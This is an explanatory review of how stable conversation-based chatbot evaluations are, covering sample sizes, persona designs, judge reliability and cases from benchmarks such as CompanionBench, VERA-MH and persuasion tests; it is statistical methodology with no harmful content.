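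A judge at temperature 0 is also still sensitive to the wording of its prompt. When *The Coin Flip Judge?* reworded the judge's prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 also doesn't affect which personas the evaluator draws. In the worked example, a judge with no randomness would lower the variance of a single rating from 4.75 to 4.35. If the simulated user and the tested model also had no randomness, the variance would still be 3.75.

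## What have stability tests of conversation evaluations found?

Since 2020, researchers have tested the stability of several conversation evaluations, either by re-sampling stored conversations or by rerunning the whole evaluation. With roughly a hundred conversations per model, these tests usually reproduce the broad ranking, but models of similar quality often swap ranks. The main results can't be compared directly because the tests differ in what is repeated and what counts as agreement.

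### Early tests

*Spot The Bot* (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2020) ranked chatbots by how well they passed for human. Two chatbots talked to each other, and crowdworkers read the start of the conversation and labelled each participant as human, bot or unsure. The researchers mixed in real human conversations so that the crowdworkers could not assume everyone was a bot. They tested three groups of chatbots, with four, five and six members, and used 45 conversations for each pair in a group.

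They then drew random subsamples of 3 to 45 conversations per pair, 1,000 times at each size, and recorded how often the most common ranking came up. A ranking counted as stable if it appeared in at least 95 per cent of the draws. The group of four reached that level with 33 conversations per pair, or 99 per chatbot, since each was paired with three others. The other two groups needed more than 40 per pair.

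Two similar chatbots caused much of the difficulty in the group of six, because they tied in some subsamples but not in others. Deriu and colleagues needed 25 conversations per pair when they left out either of the two, but still needed 40 or more when they left out any other chatbot. They concluded that evaluators have to work out the number for each group of chatbots.

All of these numbers are too low for anyone planning to collect new conversations. If no conversation appears twice in a subsample, the finite-pool factor for drawing 33 conversations from a pool of 45 is 0.27, so the scores vary only as much as they would with 124 new conversations per pair. At 45, every subsample is the whole pool, so the rankings agree by definition. A result of "more than 40" therefore mostly means that the pool was too small to determine how many conversations are needed.

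*Addressing Inquiries about History* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to a test of whether chatbots contradict themselves. While two chatbots talked, a program asked one of them about things it had said earlier, and an automatic detector checked the answers for contradictions. The researchers tested four chatbots, with at least 200 conversations per pairing. They then counted how often a subsample ranked the chatbots in the same order as three experts who had chatted with the bots themselves. With more than 100 conversations per pairing, 95 per cent of subsamples matched the experts' ranking. With 50, that many matched only after the researchers dropped one of two chatbots with similar contradiction rates.

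Agreement with experts requires the ranking to be right as well as repeatable, whereas the criterion in *Spot The Bot* requires only that it be repeatable.

Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) ran their whole evaluation twice in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*. Crowdworkers chatted with ten models on topics of their own choice and rated each conversation on seven criteria, such as whether the chatbot was fun or repetitive. Each worker also chatted with a deliberately broken chatbot, without knowing which one it was. The researchers discarded the ratings of workers who did not rate the broken chatbot clearly below the others. That left 1,075 conversations in the first run and 838 in the second, or about 108 and 84 per model.

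The overall scores from the two runs had a Pearson correlation of 0.969, which is high partly because six of the models scored well above the other four. Spearman's ρ, calculated from the published scores, is 0.90, and six of the 45 pairs of models changed order. The models in each of these six pairs had scored within about 0.1 of each other in the first run, on a standardised scale where the best and worst models were 0.78 apart.

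Ji and colleagues do not report within-model variance, but it can be calculated from their scores. It averages 0.0022, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.047. In a third run, they prescribed the conversation topic, and the resulting ranking correlated with the first run's ranking at ρ = 0.94. This is slightly higher than the correlation for the exact repeat, so any effect of the topic was too small to distinguish from noise.

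### CompanionBench

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models as emotional companions. A simulated user, trained on real conversations, played 500 personas in Chinese and 500 English counterparts, for 20 turns each. The simulated user confided more if the model's replies earned trust and withdrew if the model lectured or rushed, so two models could have very different conversations with the same persona. Judges rated each conversation from 1 to 10 on up to ten capabilities.

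To test the English ranking, Liu and colleagues drew 100 random subsets at each of four sizes and compared each subset's ranking with the ranking from all 496 conversations in the analysis. The last column of the table converts the mean ρ into the number of places a model typically moved (the root mean square of the rank differences).

| Conversations per model | Mean ρ | Lowest ρ | Typical change in rank |
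|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.971 | 0.939 | 1.9 places |
| 150 | 0.980 | 0.953 | 1.6 places |
| 200 | 0.987 | 0.969 | 1.3 places |
| 300 | 0.993 | 0.981 | 1.0 place |

In Chinese, the mean ρ with 200 conversations was 0.996. Liu and colleagues conclude that about 200 conversations are enough if only the ranking matters.

However, each subset is part of the full set it is compared with, which raises ρ. The chance errors in the subset scores and the full-set scores correlate at 0.45 for subsets of 100 and at 0.78 for subsets of 300. If the models' true levels roughly follow a bell curve, the published figures imply a ρ of about 0.93 between two separate sets of 100 conversations, and about 0.96 between two separate sets of 200. At a ρ of 0.93, a model would typically move three places in a ranking of 28 models.

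This estimate can be checked against another part of the study, in which Liu and colleagues ranked the models separately on 16 scenarios, such as grief, work and friendship, and compared each ranking with the overall one. For a scenario with 24 personas, the same calculation predicts a ρ of 0.88. The three English scenarios of that size had values of 0.875, 0.875 and 0.897. Sample size alone can therefore explain why these small groups agreed less well with the full ranking, and Liu and colleagues interpret the low values the same way.

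The scenario affected models' scores much more than their ranking. The average English score differed by 0.57 points between the easiest and hardest scenarios, more than the 0.50 points between first and fifteenth place on the English leaderboard. Language had a similar effect. The English and Chinese rankings correlated at ρ = 0.951, but 22 of the 28 models scored significantly differently in the two languages.

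Two of the more detailed measures needed at least 300 conversations. One, calibrated challenge, rates how well a model disagrees with a user who would benefit from it. For the median model, only about 20 per cent of conversations called for such disagreement, so a set of 200 contains about 40 usable ratings. The other was the deepest level of personal disclosure a model earned, which depends on a few unusually open conversations.

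Liu and colleagues also had the stored conversations judged a second time. The rankings from the two rounds had a ρ of 0.996 in Chinese and 0.953 in English. The English result is oddly lower than the 0.971 from discarding four fifths of the conversations, because random errors in single ratings should almost cancel out over 500 conversations. Either something changed between the two rounds that affected some models more than others, or the second round covered fewer conversations.

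### AgentPersonaBench

Huang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna three times on each of the four parts of their benchmark, only one of which is chat. In the other three, the model plays a persona while it fills in questionnaires, uses web pages or operates desktop programs. The results from these three parts can be compared with the chat results.

Sol scored higher than Luna in every run of every part. Its lead was 8.9 points in chat, 13.5 in desktop programs, 19.7 on web pages and 20.8 in questionnaires. The largest standard deviation over three runs was 2.0 points, for Luna on the questionnaires. The chat scores had standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.4.

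By this measure, chat looks about as stable as the desktop programs, where the standard deviations were 0.6 and 0.4, and more stable than the other two parts. But on single tasks, chat was less stable, with a Cohen's kappa between runs of 0.46 and 0.47, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 on web pages and in desktop programs. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the unscripted conversation partner.

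Kappa also gives a better estimate of how much the chat scores vary. If a model passes a share p of its tasks, the average variance of a single result between runs is p(1 − p)(1 − κ). For Sol this is 0.719 × 0.281 × 0.54 = 0.109. Dividing by 565 tasks and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.4 points, twice the observed 0.7. For Luna the same calculation gives 1.5 points, compared with an observed 0.4. The observed figures come from only three runs, so 1.4 and 1.5 are safer to plan with.

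### Comparing the tests

| Test | Models | Conversations | What was compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deriu and colleagues | 4 to 6 | 33 to over 40 per pair | Subsamples of one pool | Same ranking in 95% of subsamples |
| Li and colleagues | 4 | Over 100 per pairing | Subsamples of one pool, with experts' ranking | Experts' ranking in 95% of subsamples |
| Ji and colleagues | 10 | About 108 and 84 per model | Two complete runs | Pearson's r = 0.969 (ρ = 0.90) |
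| Liu and colleagues, re-sampling | 28 | 100 per model | Subsets with the full set | Mean ρ = 0.971 |
| Liu and colleagues, re-judging | 28 | Up to 500 per model | Two rounds of judging | ρ = 0.953 (English), 0.996 (Chinese) |
| Huang and colleagues, chat | 2 | 565 per model and run | Three runs of the same tasks | Standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.4 points |

Only Ji and colleagues compared separate sets of conversations on freely chosen topics. They found a ρ of 0.90 for ten models, with about a hundred conversations per model. CompanionBench's ρ of 0.971 came from overlapping sets of conversations. Accounting for the overlap gives an estimated 0.93 for 28 models at about the same number of conversations per model, which removes most of the gap between the two results.

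Three of the studies compare so few models that two rankings can agree by luck, so ρ is not informative. Deriu and Li and their colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the same ranking in 95 per cent of 1,000 subsamples, which could not happen by luck.

That criterion becomes very hard to meet as the number of models grows. CompanionBench would not meet it even with 300 conversations per model. At that size, the mean ρ was 0.993 and the lowest was 0.981. If 95 of the 100 subsets had reproduced the full ranking exactly, the mean would have been at least 0.999. A test of four chatbots can therefore count as stable with 99 conversations each while a test of 28 models fails with three times as many, even though the larger test may measure each model more precisely.

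None of the five studies reports both average within-model variance and rank consistency. Four focus on rankings, so a developer who sets a pass mark can't tell from their stability results how much a score might vary. Huang and colleagues report how much scores varied for two models, which doesn't show how often the 20 models on their leaderboard would change places.

### The effect of closely matched models

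In every study that compared more than two models, the instability was concentrated among models with similar scores. Du and colleagues found the same pattern among the prompts they ranked. The contradiction test measures the effect most clearly. Its two closest chatbots, DialoGPT and DialoFlow, contradicted themselves in 32.6 and 35.9 per cent of their answers, a gap of 3.3 points. If one of them is left out, the smallest gap is about 7 points.

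For a fixed chance of misordering two models, the number of conversations needed is proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the models. Doubling the gap should therefore cut the number to about a quarter. In the study, it fell by half, from 100 to 50 conversations per pairing. But these conversations came from a pool of about 200. After the finite-pool correction, 100 and 50 are equivalent to 200 and 67 new conversations, so the number needed fell to one third.

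Close scores also limit what the two recent benchmarks can show. The top three English models in CompanionBench scored 8.27, 8.24 and 8.21, and Liu and colleagues treat them as tied. The ρ over all 28 models could be high regardless of how those three are ordered.

On AgentPersonaBench's chat leaderboard, neighbouring models are at most 6.4 points apart, and more than half of neighbouring pairs are less than 2 points apart. The repeated runs, however, compared two models 8.9 points apart. If two models varied as much as Sol and Luna, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.5, but truly differed by only 1 point, a single run on the same tasks would put them in the wrong order about 31 per cent of the time. If the tasks were also new, this would happen nearly 40 per cent of the time.

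## How many conversations does a stable result need?

No single number suits every evaluation, because the number depends on how small a difference between models the evaluation has to detect. The misordering formula shows how. Let v₁ be the model-specific variance of a single rating, so that a score from n conversations has a model-specific error variance of v₁/n. Two models come out in the wrong order 5 per cent of the time when their true gap, Δ, is 1.645 times the standard deviation of the difference between their scores:

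Δ = 1.645 × √(2v₁/n), so n = 5.41 × v₁/Δ²

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of conversations needed. The table applies the formula to ratings on a ten-point scale, with v₁ at 1.3. Its last column gives the number needed for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 per cent level. This is about three times the number from the formula.

| True gap between two models | Conversations per model for the right order 95% of the time | Conversations per model for a significant difference 80% of the time |
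|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 29 | 82 |
| 0.2 points | 176 | 511 |
| 0.1 points | 704 | 2,041 |
| 0.05 points | 2,814 | 8,163 |

A longer ranking needs more conversations. Ten evenly spaced models form nine neighbouring pairs, so if each pair has a 5 per cent risk of swapping places, more than a third of runs will contain at least one swap.

One run of AgentPersonaBench was enough to separate GPT-6 Sol from GPT-6 Luna because they were 9 to 21 points apart, while Huang and colleagues report that two runs of the same model never differed by more than 4.7 points. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), which tests whether long-running AI agents ask users for information before they need it, used far fewer personas, running the same 20 three times with two models. An "oracle" version of the agent beat the default version by at least 62.7 points every time, so 20 personas were enough for that comparison.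 But the default version of the DeepSeek agent averaged only 2.2 points more than one of the other versions, and their ranking reversed in one of the three runs.

If the score itself matters, for instance when there is a pass mark, the evaluator chooses a standard error instead of a gap. The number of conversations needed is the full variance of a rating divided by the square of that standard error. With a variance of 2.5, a standard error of 0.1 points requires 250 conversations.

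### More personas or more repeats

These calculations assume one conversation per persona. Suppose instead that an evaluator holds R conversations with each of P personas. Each rating contains a persona effect, which is the same in all R conversations with that persona, and a residual, which is new each time. The score therefore averages the persona effect over only P values but the residual over all P × R, and

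variance of the score = persona variance/P + residual variance/(P × R)

Here the persona variance includes both the difficulty that a persona poses for every model and its interaction with a particular model. With a persona variance of 1.5 and a residual variance of 1.0, 200 conversations can give quite different results:

| Design | From personas | From the residual | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
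| 200 personas, 1 conversation each | 0.0075 | 0.005 | 0.0125 |
| 100 personas, 2 conversations each | 0.0150 | 0.005 | 0.0200 |
| 50 personas, 4 conversations each | 0.0300 | 0.005 | 0.0350 |

The residual part of the variance is the same in every row, so spreading the conversations over more personas never increases the variance. With two conversations per persona, an evaluator needs 160 personas, or 320 conversations, to reduce the variance to 0.0125.

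Repeat conversations with the same persona are less useful when personas behave more differently from one another. If the total number of conversations is fixed, going from one per persona to two raises the variance of the result by the share of total variance that comes from differences between personas. That share is 60 per cent in this example, but it can be much lower. *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a test of how well language models persuade simulated people, recorded three outcomes for each of 1,000 personas. With one persuasion method, 55.5 per cent of personas had both successes and failures in the DeepSeek results, compared with 24.8 per cent in the Qwen results.

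Three yes-or-no outcomes have a variance of 1/3 if they split two to one and zero if they all agree. They split for 55.5 per cent of DeepSeek's personas, so the variance within a persona averaged 0.555/3 = 0.185. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 0.25, so at least 74 per cent of DeepSeek's variance came from chance within a persona. For Qwen, the share was at least 67 per cent. Holding a second conversation with each DeepSeek persona instead of adding new personas would have raised the variance of the score by at most 26 per cent.

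Repeats are still useful for measuring that chance variation. With one conversation per persona, nobody can tell whether a low rating reflects a difficult persona or an unlucky conversation. To learn whether a chatbot always fails a particular kind of user or only does so occasionally, a developer has to run several conversations with that persona. For planning, though, repeats in a small pilot are enough, and the main evaluation can use each persona once.

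Repeats also make sense when personas are expensive. If a persona costs c times as much as a conversation, the lowest variance for a given budget comes from about

R = √(c × residual variance/persona variance)

conversations per persona. If a clinician's time makes each persona ten times as expensive as a conversation, R is 2.6 in the example, and two conversations do almost as well as three. But a persona has to be written only once. If eight models share the cost, c falls to 1.25 and R to 0.9, so one conversation per persona is best again.

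### When the personas are fixed

These calculations treat the personas as a sample of the users the evaluator cares about. If the evaluator wants to know only how a model does with these particular personas, the persona term disappears and the variance depends only on the total number of conversations. It is then 0.005 for all three designs in the table.

Treating personas as fixed is easier to justify if they cover a planned grid. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* describes SIM-VAIL, an audit of chatbots' responses to psychologically vulnerable users. Its 30 user profiles pair each of five vulnerabilities with each of six things a user might want from the chatbot. The project's web page, *SIM-VAIL*, reports 810 conversations with nine chatbots, which works out to three per profile for each chatbot. The scores can fairly describe those 30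 combinations. For vulnerable users in general, an estimate from 30 profiles run three times each would have a variance of 0.061 in the example, over twice the 0.028 from 90 different profiles.

CoMPASS (Singh and colleagues) goes further in this direction, with only four personas, each used in five types of conversation with five repeats, or 100 conversations per model. This design suits its main question, whether a user's growing attachment changes a model's behaviour, because it can compare the types of conversation on the same personas. It would be a poor way to estimate a model's average score over a wide range of users. With the example's variances, and ignoring differences between types of conversation, the variance of that estimate would be 0.385, compared with 0.025 for 100 personas used once each.

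### Giving every model the same personas

In a paired design, all models talk to the same personas, so common difficulty cancels out of the comparison. Suppose that 1.2 of the persona variance of 1.5 is common difficulty and 0.3 is interaction between persona and model. The model-specific variance of a single rating is then 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3, the value used in the first table. If each model had its own personas, the relevant variance would be the full 2.5, and detecting a gap of 0.2 points would take 339 conversations per model instead of 176.

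Miller recommends pairing for question-and-answer tests, where both models see exactly the same text. Pairing helps less with conversations because the text diverges. Both models talk to a simulated user with the same persona, but from the second message on, what the user says depends on the model's replies. The variation this adds does not cancel when one model's score is subtracted from the other's.

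For each persona, the evaluator subtracts one model's rating from the other's, then takes the variance of these differences and divides it by the number of personas. The square root of the result is the standard error of the gap. The evaluator does not need to estimate common difficulty or interaction separately.

### From a pilot to a final check

An evaluator should choose the target before seeing any results, because it is tempting afterwards to call any result stable enough. Singh and colleagues registered a minimum ρ of 0.6 for agreement between their two judges before they started, and their three main measures reached 0.62, 0.73 and 0.75. If they had not registered the minimum in advance, a reader might wonder whether they chose 0.6 so that 0.62 would pass. The target for scores is a standard error. For a ranking, it can be the smallest gap that would change a decision, with a tolerable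 chance of getting it wrong.

A pilot can estimate the variances by running two conversations for each of 50 personas on at least two models that are likely to have similar ratings. Half the squared difference between a persona's two ratings, averaged over personas, estimates the residual variance. If the residual variance is 1.0 and the 50 persona means have a variance of 2.0, the persona variance is 2.0 − 1.0/2 = 1.5.

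To compare two models, the evaluator takes the difference between their mean ratings for each persona. In the example, these differences have a variance of 2 × (0.3 + 1.0/2) = 1.6. Planning for one conversation per persona means adding back half the residual variance for each model, which raises the total to 2.6. Detecting a gap of Δ between the models then takes 1.645² × 2.6/Δ² personas, or 176 for a gap of 0.2. A variance estimated from 50 personas is typically off by about 20 per cent, so 176 personas could easily be too few. Adding a fifth, for about 210 personas, makes the sample large enough roughly four times out of five.

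After the main run, the evaluator can plot both measures against the number of conversations. To do this, the evaluator randomly splits the personas into two separate groups, scores every model on each group, and records the variance and ρ between the two sets of scores. All conversations with the same persona have to stay in the same group, or the comparison will miss part of the persona variance. Repeating this over a few hundred random splits, at several group sizes, gives an average for each size. The next table shows the approximate results expected from the example's variances for a large set of models whose true levels follow a bell curve with a variance of 0.3.

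| Personas per group, one conversation each | Average within-model variance | Average ρ between two separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.95 |
| 200 (extrapolated) | 0.0125 | 0.98 |

With 200 personas, the groups can't be larger than 100, so the last row has to come from a formula. For variance, that formula is S²/n. For ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula is a reasonable approximation. Stanford AIMS Lab uses it to link the reliability of half a test to that of the whole. If two groups of a given size correlate at r, groups k times as large should correlate at

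kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

A ρ of 0.85 between groups of 100 implies about 0.92 between groups of 200. Reaching 0.95 would take about 335 personas.

The final check is to generate new conversations, because splitting stored ones cannot reveal a change that affects a whole run. With 200 personas used once each and a residual variance of 1.0, the squared difference between a model's scores from two runs on the same personas should average 2 × 1.0/200 = 0.01. The average over eight models will exceed 0.019 by chance only about one time in 20. A larger value suggests that something other than the conversations has changed. A run with new personas tests whether the result holds beyond the original set.

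*Ask Now, Use Later* reports a discrepancy that a single run would not have revealed. One version of the DeepSeek agent, instructed to always ask, scored 26.5 per cent in the original run and 32.9, 31.3 and 30.6 per cent in three re-runs. The re-run scores are much closer to one another than to the original. With so few runs and several versions tested, the gap could still be due to chance, but a developer would want to investigate it before publishing the original score.

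### VERA-MH as a full case

Belli and colleagues recommend running VERA-MH, the suicide-safety test, with 100 personas, two conversations per persona, and at most 30 turns per conversation. Judging every conversation twice on five dimensions gives 100 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 2,000 data points per chatbot. In May 2026 they estimated the cost at about $220 per chatbot, with two models available to play the users and two to act as judges. If that covers one set of 200 conversations, each conversation costs about $1.10.

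The 2,000 data points carry much less information than 2,000 independent ones would. Each dimension is scored separately, based on 400 ratings of 200 conversations with 100 personas. Conversations with the ten personas who have no suicide risk should normally count as "not relevant" and be excluded from the percentages, which leaves about 180 conversations with 90 personas.

Suppose a chatbot gets the top rating in half of these conversations, and personas account for 60 per cent of the variance, as in the example. The 60 per cent is an assumption, since Belli and colleagues do not report this share. The standard error is then 4.7 percentage points if the personas represent a wider population and 2.4 points if they are fixed. With two thousand independent ratings, it would be 1.1 points. Two such chatbots would have to be at least 5.5 to 11 points apart for a 95 per cent chance of ranking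 them in the right order, depending on how much of the persona variance cancels when both face the same personas.

Under the same assumption, most of the gain in stability came from adding personas. VERA-MH originally had ten. Running each of those 20 times would also produce 200 conversations, but with the example's variances, the score's variance would be 0.155, almost eight times the present design's 0.020. The second conversation per persona reduces the variance only from 0.025 to 0.020. If the published personas are treated as the whole test, the second conversation helps more because it halves the variance, from 0.010 to 0.005.

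However, new personas take work to create. A language model drafted each biography, and clinicians checked the final list. Shortening the conversations would also save money. The tested chatbot alone takes in 6 to 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per evaluation, because it reprocesses the whole conversation before every reply. Input therefore grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length, and with a limit of 15 turns, the same budget would cover two to four times as many conversations. The limit would also miss any risk that a user mentions only near the end of a longer conversation.

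A safety test may have to catch rare failures as well as estimate an average. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 1 per cent of conversations, 200 independent conversations have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 300 conversations. If the judge recognises only four in five dangerous replies, a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one takes about 370.

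That detection rate is realistic. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared VERA-MH's judges with clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, using an earlier version of the test with ten personas and 90 conversations, 30 for each of three chatbots. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation. When the clinicians' consensus rating was "high potential for harm", the four judge models gave the same rating in 77 to 85 per cent of cases.

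Bentley and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

| Who rated the same conversations | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with one another | 0.77 |
| Clinicians' consensus and GPT-4o as judge | 0.81 |
| Four judge models with one another | 0.78 |
| The same judge model in five runs | 0.92 to 0.98 |

In the first version of VERA-MH, described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), two clinicians gave the same rating 36 to 48 per cent of the time, depending on the dimension. In the validation study, 83 per cent of pairs of clinicians' ratings matched. Belli and colleagues attribute the improvement to a new rubric that breaks each dimension into narrow questions.

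The agreement figures suggest that a second judging helps more when a different model does it. One minus alpha is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the judge. For a single judge model this is 2 to 8 per cent, so asking the same model twice would lower the variance of a conversation's rating by 4 per cent at most. Between different models it is 22 per cent, so using two of them would lower the variance by about 11 per cent. Bentley and colleagues recommend pooling several judges, though mainly because a model may favour its own replies.

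These figures all compare different ratings of the same conversations, so they don't show how much a chatbot's score would change with other conversations. In the study, clinicians' impression of how openly the simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts matched the persona's written instructions in only 36.5 per cent of ratings, although most mismatches were by one level. If personas written to differ in openness behave much alike, 100 of them cover less variety than intended.

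Belli and colleagues recommend 100 personas with two conversations each. To support this, they point to an upcoming preprint on rating stability that is to include the effect of the number of runs per persona, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Their paper reports neither average within-model variance nor rank consistency. They write only that they believe the larger set of personas and at least two runs of each are enough.

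Belli and colleagues could produce some of them at no extra cost. They list text statistics for ten chatbots, so they could split the stored conversations into two groups of 50 personas and compare the rankings. The code and personas are public, so outsiders could also run four chatbots twice for about $1,760. Four models are too few for a meaningful ρ, but the second run would show how far each percentage moves when the personas stay the same.

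## Can a stable evaluation still mislead?

A stable evaluation can still be wrong. Rating variance and rank consistency only compare an evaluation's results with one another, so neither can reveal an error that recurs in every conversation. If a judge is consistently biased towards some models, repeated evaluations can produce the same wrong ranking.

Suppose two models have true levels of 7.2 and 7.0, and the judge gives the weaker one an extra 0.5 points because it writes more warmly. The weaker model then appears to lead by 0.3 points, and adding conversations makes this wrong order more stable. With the model-specific variance of 1.3 per rating used in the previous section, the weaker model comes out ahead on 97 per cent of subsets of 100 conversations and 99.99 per cent of subsets of 400.

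In practice, a judge can be both highly repeatable and strongly biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 16 language models for both properties by having them pick the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest position bias. Each pair of answers appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position in 69 per cent of its verdicts. A judge that rates one conversation at a time can't have this particular bias, but it can favour a certain style just as consistently.

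### Simulated patients who are all severely ill

A simulated user can also repeat an error consistently. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, six language models played five patients from published case reports. The real patients had scored between 2.64 and 5.25 on a 0-to-6 questionnaire about eating-disorder symptoms. Each model played each patient up to 50 times at each of three levels of detail, then filled in the questionnaire in character. For five of the six models, the standard deviation was only 2 to 4 per cent of the mean. In 30 per cent of the combinations of question and condition, the answer was identical in every run.

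All six models rated the patients as more severe than their published scores, which averaged 3.86. The average error ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, or 12 to 30 per cent of the scale's range. The models scored the most severe patient within half a point of the published score, but they scored the mildest, published at 2.64, between 4.08 and 5.37. Four of the models also scored the second most severe patient above the most severe one, so subtracting a constant would not correct the scores.

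The researchers trace the error to a stereotype. Answers about dietary restraint varied with the case, but answers about body shape and weight were close to the maximum for every patient. Adding detail to the persona made almost no difference, and longer conversations made the scores slightly less accurate in four of the five models tested. Other language models, which saw only what the simulated patients had written, rated the patients' severity at 5.15 on average, close to the patients' own average of 5.20. The exaggeration was therefore already in the text, and a judge who read it accurately would not have detected it.

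The sample is small, with five cases, all of them women, and each published score comes from a single questionnaire. But random errors in those scores are unlikely to explain why all six models scored too high on four of the five patients.

Unrealistic users can even make an evaluation look more stable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who carried out 165 customer-service tasks that a simulated user normally performs. The simulated users were more uniform in style and more cooperative, and they rated the agent more favourably. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, two people who worked on the same writing topic with the same assistant rated the interaction differently in 78.5 per cent of cases, and by more than one point out of ten in 41.9 per cent. Replacing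 such people with a uniform simulated user would probably reduce within-model variance, but the results would be less informative about real use.

### Nine tests of persuasion

A stable score can also mislead readers who think it measures something broader than it does. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests of how persuasive language models are and ran them on the same fifteen models. In some tests the model writes a single text, and in others it tries to persuade a simulated person in conversation, for example to eat less meat, support a political claim or give money to a con artist. Where a test needed them, GPT-4.1-mini played this person and GPT-4o was the judge.

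Stability was checked by comparing random halves of each test's items and applying the Spearman–Brown formula. Eight of the nine tests had split-half reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99. The ninth, a debate in which the model defends a wrong answer, had a reliability of 0.74.

The eight reliable tests nevertheless ranked the models' persuasiveness differently. The average ρ between two tests was 0.25, and the highest was 0.73. Across all nine tests, seven models came first at least once, and Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on two tests and last on another. The smallest models usually ranked near the bottom, which accounted for most of the agreement between tests. Among the five frontier models, the average ρ was 0.00.

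Noise explains little of this. If two tests have reliabilities r₁ and r₂ and their rankings correlate at ρ, the correlation without noise would be about

ρ / √(r₁ × r₂)

Correcting for unreliability raises a ρ of 0.25 only to 0.28 when both measures have a reliability of 0.90. Dementaviciute and colleagues used the lowest plausible reliability for each test, which gives the largest correction, and the average correlation still rose only to 0.29. Researchers commonly expect a correlation of about 0.7 between two measures of the same thing. The choice of models adds uncertainty, but the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for the uncorrected average was only 0.50.

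Refusals account for part of the disagreement. A refused attempt scored zero, so a model could rank low because it declined the task. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, refused every round of a game in which it had to trick someone into saying a codeword. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average ρ to 0.34. Some models also declined indirectly. When asked to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64 per cent of its paragraphs. Counting only paragraphs that supported the claim raised that test's average correlation with the other reliable tests from −0.26 to 0.38.

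The type of task may matter too. The five tests of rational persuasion correlated with one another at an average ρ of 0.56, compared with 0.03 for the three tests of manipulation. With so few tests, this difference was no longer significant after correction for the 18 groupings the researchers tried.

Each test may still be a good measure of its own task. But a developer could run one stable test of manipulation, get a low score, and conclude that the model can't manipulate people, when it may only have been unwilling to do so in that test. The problem extends beyond persuasion. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled with the same capability ranked models consistently, while those labelled with the same safety concept did not. The paper doesn't treat this as proof of poor design, since a safety concept may have several distinct parts.

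### Random subsets and subsets by kind of user

In the persuasion test about eating less meat, the model talks to two personas, one easy to persuade and one hard. The pooled score had a reliability of 0.82, but the model rankings from the two personas were negatively correlated (ρ = −0.30). Comparing random halves could not reveal this disagreement because each half contained both personas in equal numbers.

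The same is true of any random subset, which keeps roughly the same mix of users as the full set. Suppose half the personas are talkative and half are reserved. Chatbot A averages 9 with talkative users and 5 with reserved ones, while chatbot B averages 6 with both. A scores 7 overall and B scores 6. If ratings within each group have a variance of 1, A will lead on all but about two in 100,000 random subsets of 100 personas. Yet B does better on average with reserved users, and it would be the better choice overall if more than three quarters of the real users were reserved.

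An evaluator can find such a reversal only by grouping the conversations by kind of user and ranking the models within each group. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with seven models. They gave AI agents faulty instructions, such as ones missing a detail, and let the agents ask a simulated user for clarification. The user had one of five decision-making styles: rational, intuitive, dependent, avoidant or spontaneous.

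The Pearson correlations between the models' success rates with different user personas ranged from 0.14 to 0.95. Results were almost the same for rational and intuitive users but very different for spontaneous and avoidant users. Qwen3 came second with spontaneous users and sixth with avoidant ones, and GPT-OSS-120B did the reverse. Spearman's ρ, calculated from the published success rates, ranges from 0.04 to 0.93 and averages 0.53 over the ten pairs of personas.

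Seven models are too few to measure any of these correlations precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.14 runs from about −0.7 to 0.8. Persona groups are also smaller than the full set, so their rankings are noisier. In CompanionBench, this noise was enough to explain the low correlations for small scenario groups. An evaluator should therefore compare the ρ between two persona groups with the ρ between random groups of the same size. If ρ is 0.9 for the random groups and 0.3 for the persona groups, the models' ranking depends on the kind of user.

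Differences between real groups of people can be large as well. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States complete shopping tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The study used only one agent, so it can't show whether a ranking would change, but an average over both groups hides the 11-point gap.

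### Why stability is still necessary

Stability tests are still useful. Norman and colleagues call test–retest reliability necessary but insufficient for a good judge, and the persuasion study illustrates why it is necessary. If its tests had had reliabilities of only 0.36, the same average ρ of 0.25 would have corresponded to about 0.7 without noise. The tests could then have been measuring the same thing without the results revealing it. Because the reliabilities were high, the disagreement needs an explanation other than noise.

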